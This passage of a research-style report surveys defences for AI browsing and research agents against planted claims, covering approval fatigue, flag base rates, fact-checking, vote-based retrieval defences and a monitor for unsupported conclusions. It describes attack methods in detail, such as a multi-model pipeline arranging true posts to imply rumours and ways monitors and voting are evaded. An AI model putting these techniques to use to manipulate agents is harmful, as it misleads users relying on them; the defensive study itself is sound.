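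The remaining choice is to ask the user, as Li and colleagues recommend, but ordinary work crosses between sites often enough to make this inconvenient. In experiments by Zverev and colleagues, 22 of 56 harmless tasks required information to pass from one origin to another. SOPGuard generated only 0.22 approval requests per completed task, but only writing data from one origin into another triggers a request. Requests at every new domain would interrupt most research sessions several times.

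### How people respond to frequent requests

Security researchers have long worried that people get used to warnings and stop reading them. The best recent figures concern approval prompts in AI agents, not browser warnings, but they are still relevant because a request at each new domain would also be frequent and nearly always harmless.

Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. The website Hyrax reports that in a test with dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while an automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Hyrax's figures are second-hand, and Anthropic used the comparison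 to justify making automatic review the default. The decline within a session still fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found the same pattern in interviews with software practitioners, who said they grew less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. Eighty of the reports involved people who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that did not explain what a command would do. A prompt asking whether to open glucoband.example would be just as uninformative, because the user cannot tell from the name who owns the site.

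Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to protect users. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action. A second group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. However, the second group blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than the first.

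Most people in that group had chosen "ask" for nearly every rule, so they still had to make the decisions later. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The groups differed in several ways, and Yan does not attribute the result to any single feature. But the result is evidence against the idea that people will decide well as long as the software asks them less often.

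Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Hyrax, although they approve almost every individual prompt. People may read a plan more carefully because it gives them something to judge. If so, a single summary before a purchase, showing which sites support the choice and how the agent reached them, would probably work better than eight questions about domain names.

### How often the flag would be right

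Attacks are rare compared with ordinary browsing, so even a flag that catches every attack can be wrong nearly every time. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 session in 1,000 contains manufactured corroboration. The flag fires in every attacked session and in 95% of honest ones, since most research covers more than one site. Out of a million sessions, it fires in 1,000 attacked ones and 949,050 honest ones. The share of flagged sessions that contain an attack is

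1,000 / (1,000 + 949,050) = 0.00105,

or about 0.1%. Before the flag fired, the chance of an attack was also 0.1%, so the agent has learned almost nothing. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 1/0.95, which is 1.05.

Suppose a narrower trigger fires in 60% of attacked sessions and 2% of honest ones. A flag then multiplies the odds of an attack by 30. The trigger fires in 600 attacked sessions and 19,980 honest ones, so about 2.9% of flagged sessions contain an attack.

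| Sessions with an attack | Flag at every new domain: share of flagged sessions with an attack | Narrower trigger: share of flagged sessions with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% | 23% |

*All figures are invented or follow from invented rates. Nobody has measured how common these attacks are in ordinary browsing.*

The narrower trigger flags almost 50 times fewer honest sessions, but it misses 400 of the 1,000 attacks and still raises about 33 false flags for each correct one. If it kept catching 60% of attacks, it would have to flag no more than about 1 in 1,700 honest sessions for half of its flags to be correct.

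Almost any number of false alarms is acceptable if flags are only logged silently, but not if each one requires a response from the user. If users stopped attacks at the same 13.6% rate as Anthropic's testers, the narrower trigger would prevent about 82 of the 1,000 attacks and interrupt users needlessly nearly 20,000 times. The figure of 82 is only an illustration, because judging a website differs from judging a command.

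A similar estimate can be made from the effects measured in ScamWorld, where the warning reduced successful scams by 24 percentage points and completed tasks on legitimate sites by 3. If an agent met a scam site in 1 session in 1,000, then in 100,000 sessions the warning would prevent 24 scams and stop about 3,000 legitimate tasks. The 3-point loss is uncertain, because it corresponds to only about five of 159 runs if each of the three models visited all 53 legitimate sites. A user might still accept this trade-off when a scam could empty a bank account, but probably not when looking for restaurant tips.

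### Narrower triggers

Domain age is an obvious way to narrow the flag, because scammers often use a new domain and abandon it quickly. Software can look up a registration date at once, while blocklists often lag behind new sites. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Google Safe Browsing, which warns browsers about dangerous sites, flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites and took 4.5 days on average. But a patient attacker can wait or buy an old domain. In the data-void experiment, pages on a domain more than six years old did well. A subdomain of github.io has no registration date of its own, and a small company that has just launched an honest product also has a young domain.

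Flagging only links from user-generated content would have raised a flag in the Columbia attack without producing a notice for every search result. The software would need to identify which parts of a page were written by members of the public, and the labels that Prismata attaches to parts of a page could supply this information. Flagging would also be less drastic than banning user-generated content. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that a ban would lose a great deal of genuine experience and still leave other kinds of poisoned pages.

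An attacker can avoid this trigger by leaving out the link. If a comment praises a wristband by name, the agent may search for the name and reach the seller's site through an ordinary result, which the log would list only as "search result". To catch this, the software would have to record that the search term first appeared in a stranger's comment. The record of claims could include this, and it would give the agent more information than the change of domain does.

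A third possible trigger is a claim being about to lead to a purchase or installation, regardless of how the agent reached the site. Payments need the most attention because the agents in ScamWorld went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The trigger also has to stop the agent until the check is complete, since agents that fell for a scam took a median of only two actions between when the telltale sign first appeared and the final step.

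For installations, the software can compare official records instead of collecting more web pages. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* simulates an attacker altering a package registry to name a malicious source. Comparing the registry with the signed build record exposed the change in all 450 cases, whereas a system that trusted the registry alone accepted it every time. The check confirms that a package came from a particular repository but cannot show that the repository's owner is honest, so an attacker who publishes a fake tool under their own name would pass.

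A developer could require two of these conditions together. If each held in 77% of attacked sessions and 14% of honest ones, and the two were independent, both would hold in about 59% and 2%, close to the rates in the example. In practice, the combined trigger would fire in more than 2% of honest sessions because the conditions tend to occur together. An honest start-up launching a gadget, for example, is likely to have a young domain, attract links from forums and ask for payment.

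None of the triggers would protect a user who only wants an answer about established products on old domains. If no purchase follows and nobody posted a link, a planted recommendation could go unflagged.

### What a test would have to measure

A fair test could give an agent the five kinds of page set in the table of honest and faked agreement, with no note, a plain domain note, or a domain note with an added instruction to look for a common author. Another group should get an irrelevant note of the same length, so that the researchers can tell whether the domain information changed the answer or any interruption would have.

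The test also needs true claims that set off the flag, so researchers can count false rejections. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) includes such a task, in which an automatic system flags an accurate, well-sourced Wikipedia edit and the agent has to leave it in place.

Refusals to answer should be counted separately from deceptions. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) distinguishes cases in which a fake document deceives an agent from those in which the agent isn't deceived but can no longer answer, and counts both as successful attacks. A domain note could produce the second result without any attacker, by making the agent too suspicious to recommend a good wristband.

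To reliably detect a fall in endorsements from 50% to 40%, such a test would need about 390 cases for each version of the note, or fewer if researchers gave every version the same questions. SearchGEO had 44 cases for each model and attack.

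## Fact-checking and voting across sources

An agent can also look for outside evidence about a claim, as a fact-checker would, or draw a separate answer from each document and see which answer has the most support. Both methods judge the claim without considering how the agent came to read it.

### The five steps of a fact-check

Schlichtkrull proposes that agents borrow from automated fact-checking, in which software imitates the work of professional fact-checkers. The process has five steps:

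1. Choose which claims to check, since every check costs time and money.
2. Search for evidence that supports or refutes the claim.
3. Find out who is behind each source and how far to trust it.
4. Decide whether to believe the claim, with a rule for cases where the evidence is missing or contradictory.
5. Explain to the user which sources the agent believed and why.

The experiment used 60 invented scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each, a research agent's search returned one misleading document, and the agent had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Some agents also received a sentence refuting the document, a critical account of its source, or both.

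| What the model received | Average share of documents passed on | Range across 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| The document alone | 88% | 62–98% |
| The document and a refutation | 39% | 3–77% |
| The document and a warning about its source | 15% | 0–50% |
| The document and both | 5% | 0–32% |

*Averages calculated from Schlichtkrull's results for each model.*

The warning about the source worked better than the refutation on all 19 models, so a note describing who runs a site may help much more than one that gives only its domain. But somebody has to find that information first, and in this experiment Schlichtkrull supplied it. The refutations and warnings were always correct, so the results show how well models use good evidence, not whether they can find it.

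Every document in the test was misleading, so the experiment can't show how often the same warnings would have made the models reject honest documents.

Fake charities were the hardest case. Without help, the models passed nearly all of them along, and Claude Sonnet 4 passed along all ten, although it rejected all ten healthcare documents. Schlichtkrull points out that people give most in the days after a disaster, when there may be little reliable evidence online about who is collecting the money. A fact-checker that searches then may find only the charity's own pages.

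Real fact-checking software is also much less accurate than the prepared refutations. According to Schlichtkrull, the best systems correctly verify 60–65% of real-world claims. Suppose a checker is right 65% of the time about both true and false claims, and an agent gives it 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. It would catch about 32 of the false claims and misjudge more than 330 true ones. Some of those misjudgements would be "not enough evidence" verdicts rather than rejections, but with so many errors, the agent has to choose carefully what to check.

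A good score on a security test does not show that an agent can do any of this. Schlichtkrull notes that AgentDojo, one such test, concentrates on malicious instructions. Developers also report resistance to prompt injection in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, but those figures cover planted claims only if the developer tested them as well as planted commands. In SearchGEO, Gemini 3 Flash almost never followed a hidden command but usually accepted a claim when three pages agreed on it.

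### Where the checker looks

Suppose an agent has read that the Apollo-9 wristband measures blood sugar as accurately as a finger-prick test. A checker searches for "Apollo-9 accurate as finger-prick test", which in effect asks the search engine for pages that repeat the claim. It finds the marketer's fake institute, gadget-news article and forum thread, counts three sources in favour and none against, and marks the claim as verified. The check leaves the user worse off, because the false claim now comes with a reassuring verdict. The checking agent that Zhu and colleagues tested had this weakness.

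A developer could instead decide beforehand that the checker will compare any claim about a device's medical performance with the national regulator's register of authorised devices. The checker looks up the Apollo-9 and finds no entry. The missing entry doesn't prove that the wristband is inaccurate, but a regulator would normally have to authorise a device that people use to manage diabetes. The checker can report that it found no authorisation, and the marketer can't change that result by publishing more pages.

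The software should store the register's address, because a search for the register might lead to an imitation. It should also ignore any authority that the page itself recommends, since the marketer of a fake wristband could also invent a standards board to certify it. If the checker finds an entry, it has to read what the regulator authorised. Approval to count steps is not evidence that a device can measure blood sugar, and some registers record only that a company has submitted its details.

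A manufacturer's own site is a good place to check outsiders' claims about its products, such as a fake support number or download link in a forum post. It is useless for checking the manufacturer's praise of itself, as in the Apollo-9 example, where the manufacturer would be the source of the lie.

Schlichtkrull also recommends searching databases of published fact-checks, such as Google's Fact Check Explorer, because misleading claims often recur. This could work well for the Pravda network's better-known stories, but it would not help with a recently invented product.

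Many ordinary questions have no suitable authority to consult. A list of licensed food businesses might have shown that Sol Azteca, the restaurant invented for the WARP experiment, did not exist, but it could not show whether a real restaurant was any good, which is what the user wanted to know. For questions of taste or quality, the agent usually has to rely on reviews and judge whether they are independent.

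### One vote per document

Voting requires no outside authority. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, the first version with a mathematical guarantee. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents that software has fetched for the question.

RobustRAG divides the documents into small groups, which may be single documents. The model answers from each group alone, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. Because the model never sees the groups together, a malicious document can't affect how it reads the other groups.

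The software then has to count answers that may mean the same thing in different words, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". It extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. A page that repeats a brand's name fifty times therefore adds only one to the name's count. The model writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the documents again.

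The guarantee is easiest to follow for a multiple-choice question with one document per group. An attacker who inserts *k′* documents cannot change the outcome, whatever those documents contain, if the leading answer among the remaining honest documents is more than *k′* votes ahead of the runner-up. For example, if three of ten results are fabricated and the seven honest pages all agree, their lead of seven is safe. If the honest pages split five to two, the lead is only three, and the attacker could force a tie by supporting the second answer.

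Xiang and colleagues point out that no method can reliably find the right answer from the documents alone unless the useful honest documents outnumber the malicious ones. Their tests mostly assumed that one document in ten was malicious. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and could guarantee correct answers to 38% under attack. Against actual attacks, it reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The tests used early models such as GPT-3.5.

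### Counting ten results

Whether fabricated pages win a vote depends on how many honest pages address the claim and on whether the software counts pages with a shared origin as one vote.

| The ten search results | Merged? | Votes for the false claim | Votes against | Does the false claim win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fabricated, 7 honest | No | 3 | 7 | No |
| 3 fabricated, 2 honest, 5 that don't address the claim | No | 3 | 2 | Yes |
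| 6 fabricated, 4 honest | No | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 6 fabricated copies of one text, 4 honest | Yes | 1 | 4 | No |
| 6 fabricated with no shared text, 4 honest | Yes | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 fabricated with no shared text, 7 honest, of which 6 reprint one agency report | Yes | 3 | 2 | Yes |

*Constructed examples. The honest pages are independent unless the table states otherwise, and the software merges only pages whose text it can match.*

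In the last example, merging makes the vote go wrong. The software correctly reduces six reprints to one report, but it can't detect that one marketer wrote the three fabricated pages. Honest newspapers don't hide their copying, so a text-based detector may remove more honest votes than dishonest ones.

Recommendations are harder still, because honest reviewers often prefer different products. If seven reviewers choose five different wristbands, with at most two votes for any one, three planted pages recommending the Apollo-9 would win the vote. The attacker in SearchGEO usually wanted a recommendation and controlled three of the ten results, so voting might not have stopped the attack.

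### Keeping the documents that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the keyword count with a search for contradictions. The model answers the question from each document separately, and a second model compares every pair of answers, which takes 45 comparisons for ten documents. The software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked search results. The first model writes the final answer from the full text of the chosen documents.

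ReliabilityRAG keeps details that RobustRAG loses. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies without an attack, a judge gave them 81 out of 100 with no defence, 80 with ReliabilityRAG and 61 with RobustRAG. On questions about recent news, a malicious command in the top result reduced accuracy from 77% to 49% without a defence, but only from 76% to 70% with ReliabilityRAG. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for attacks that use false statements.

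The method's main guarantee assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction detector rarely makes mistakes. Under those conditions, the chance of choosing a malicious document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows. If the detector never makes a mistake, the method is safe as long as fewer than half of the documents are malicious. So if three out of ten pages are fabricated, only the guarantee that requires a perfect detector can apply, and if six are, neither does. The actual detector was about 91% accurate on ordinary pairs of sentences and 70% on deliberately difficult ones.

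Both guarantees also depend on false answers contradicting true ones. This assumption is reasonable for a question with one answer, such as which car sold best last year. But if the user asks which wristbands can measure blood sugar, a page that adds the Apollo-9 to the list may not contradict any other page, so the method would keep it. If the user asks for the best wristband, honest reviewers contradict each other, and three planted pages may form the largest consistent set.

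A version for longer lists relies more heavily on search rank. It repeatedly draws two documents at random, answers from each pair and then looks for the largest consistent set of answers. By default, each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it. In a list of 50, the top three documents have about 27% of the sampling weight, and at least one of them appears in nearly half of the pairs. The bottom 20 together have less than 4% of the weight.

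The strongest result is that the method still performed reasonably well when the attacker controlled up to 40% of the documents, but Shen and colleagues placed the malicious documents at the bottom of the list. With the default weights, those 20 documents would have had about a seventh of the influence of three pages at the top, where SearchGEO put its pages. Weighting by rank helps only if attackers find it hard to reach the top places.

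Newer work has not necessarily tested harder cases. *PRA-RAG* (2026) proposes another method with a guarantee, but its experiments corrupt only one of the eight retrieved texts by default.

### True statements that mislead

Fact-checking and voting both struggle when every statement is true. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an attack that arranges true posts about a news event so that a reader will infer a rumour that none of the posts states. One model selects true material and drafts a story. A second cuts the story into short posts and puts them in a suggestive order. A third rejects anything untrue and sends back drafts that aren't persuasive enough. In the simulation, different fake accounts then publish the posts, which makes them look like separate reports.

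The researchers tried to make agents accept 1,090 rumours about six real events. On average, proprietary models accepted 74.4% and open-weight models 70.6%. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most resistant of the 14 models, accepting 42.4%. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, and the agents were wrong to treat those as established. All the models are now fairly old.

A follow-up later that year, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of posts about Ahmed Merabet, a police officer killed in the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. The posts placed him at the scene when the attack began and later reported his death. An agent concluded that he was the first victim, although neither fact shows the order of the deaths. Agents can make the same kind of mistake when nobody is trying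 to mislead them. The paper cites an Anthropic report in which a Claude agent wrongly inferred that a real company was part of an authorised security exercise, partly because the company's name resembled that of the fictional target.

When five agents read the same selection of posts and voted, the majority still accepted 60–75% of the rumours, depending on the model family. A judge that received the posts and all five reports accepted 58–70%. Because the agents had all read the same posts, their votes were not independent.

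Getting a separate answer from each post, as RobustRAG does, would probably work better. No single post establishes who died first, so the model should answer "I don't know" each time. Nobody appears to have tried this. The method would also prevent the agent from reaching sound conclusions that require several documents, such as calculating a journey time from a departure time and an arrival time.

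### A monitor for unsupported conclusions

The researchers first looked for the posts that most persuaded each model. Deleting the most influential post reversed the model's acceptance of the rumour in 15.5% of the feeds, compared with 4.8% for a random post. But honest narratives also depend on influential posts, so an agent can't treat influence as a sign of manipulation.

Their Grounded Monitor instead checks whether any post directly supports the claim. A model labels each post as direct support, suggestive, opposing or irrelevant. The software then calculates how strongly the *n* posts promote the claim:

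(direct + suggestive − opposing) / ⌈*n*/2⌉,

where ⌈*n*/2⌉ is half the number of posts, rounded up, and the software limits the result to between 0 and 1. The alarm goes off if the result is at least 0.5 and no post gives direct support.

Suppose a marketer publishes three true statements about a wristband: a hospital bought 500 of them, the founder used to design glucose meters, and the screen displays a blood-sugar figure. The marketer leaves out that the hospital uses them to count steps and that the figure is a guess based on the wearer's age and weight. All three statements are suggestive rather than direct support, so the formula gives 3/2. The software reduces this to 1, and the alarm goes off.

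In tests, the monitor flagged 91.1% of the misleading feeds and 4.4% of ordinary feeds about the same events. The ordinary feeds were an easy comparison because nobody had arranged them to promote a claim. Hu and colleagues also used the attack software to build persuasive feeds for 80 true claims. The monitor found no direct support in 61% of these feeds, and on average they promoted their claims about as strongly as the misleading feeds did. The monitor would therefore probably raise many false alarms about true claims that depend on several pieces of evidence.

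When the alarm went off, the agent received a warning that no post established the claim. The researchers also added "uncertain" as an answer option. Together, these changes raised the accuracy of four models by 11 to 29 percentage points when the posts used real names, and by 6 to 14 points when the researchers replaced the names and generated new posts. The researchers did not test the new option without the warning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from each change.

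Final accuracy was a modest 68–77% with fictional names, and lower for every model with real names. Of the 238 claims, 158 were rumours, and the researchers counted "uncertain" as a correct response to a rumour, so an agent that never accepted a claim would have scored 66%.

The monitor would also miss most of the attacks in SearchGEO. It labels a post as direct support if the post would establish the claim if true, but doesn't check whether the post is true. A planted page stating that the wristband matches a finger-prick test would therefore count as direct support, and one such page is enough to keep the alarm from going off.
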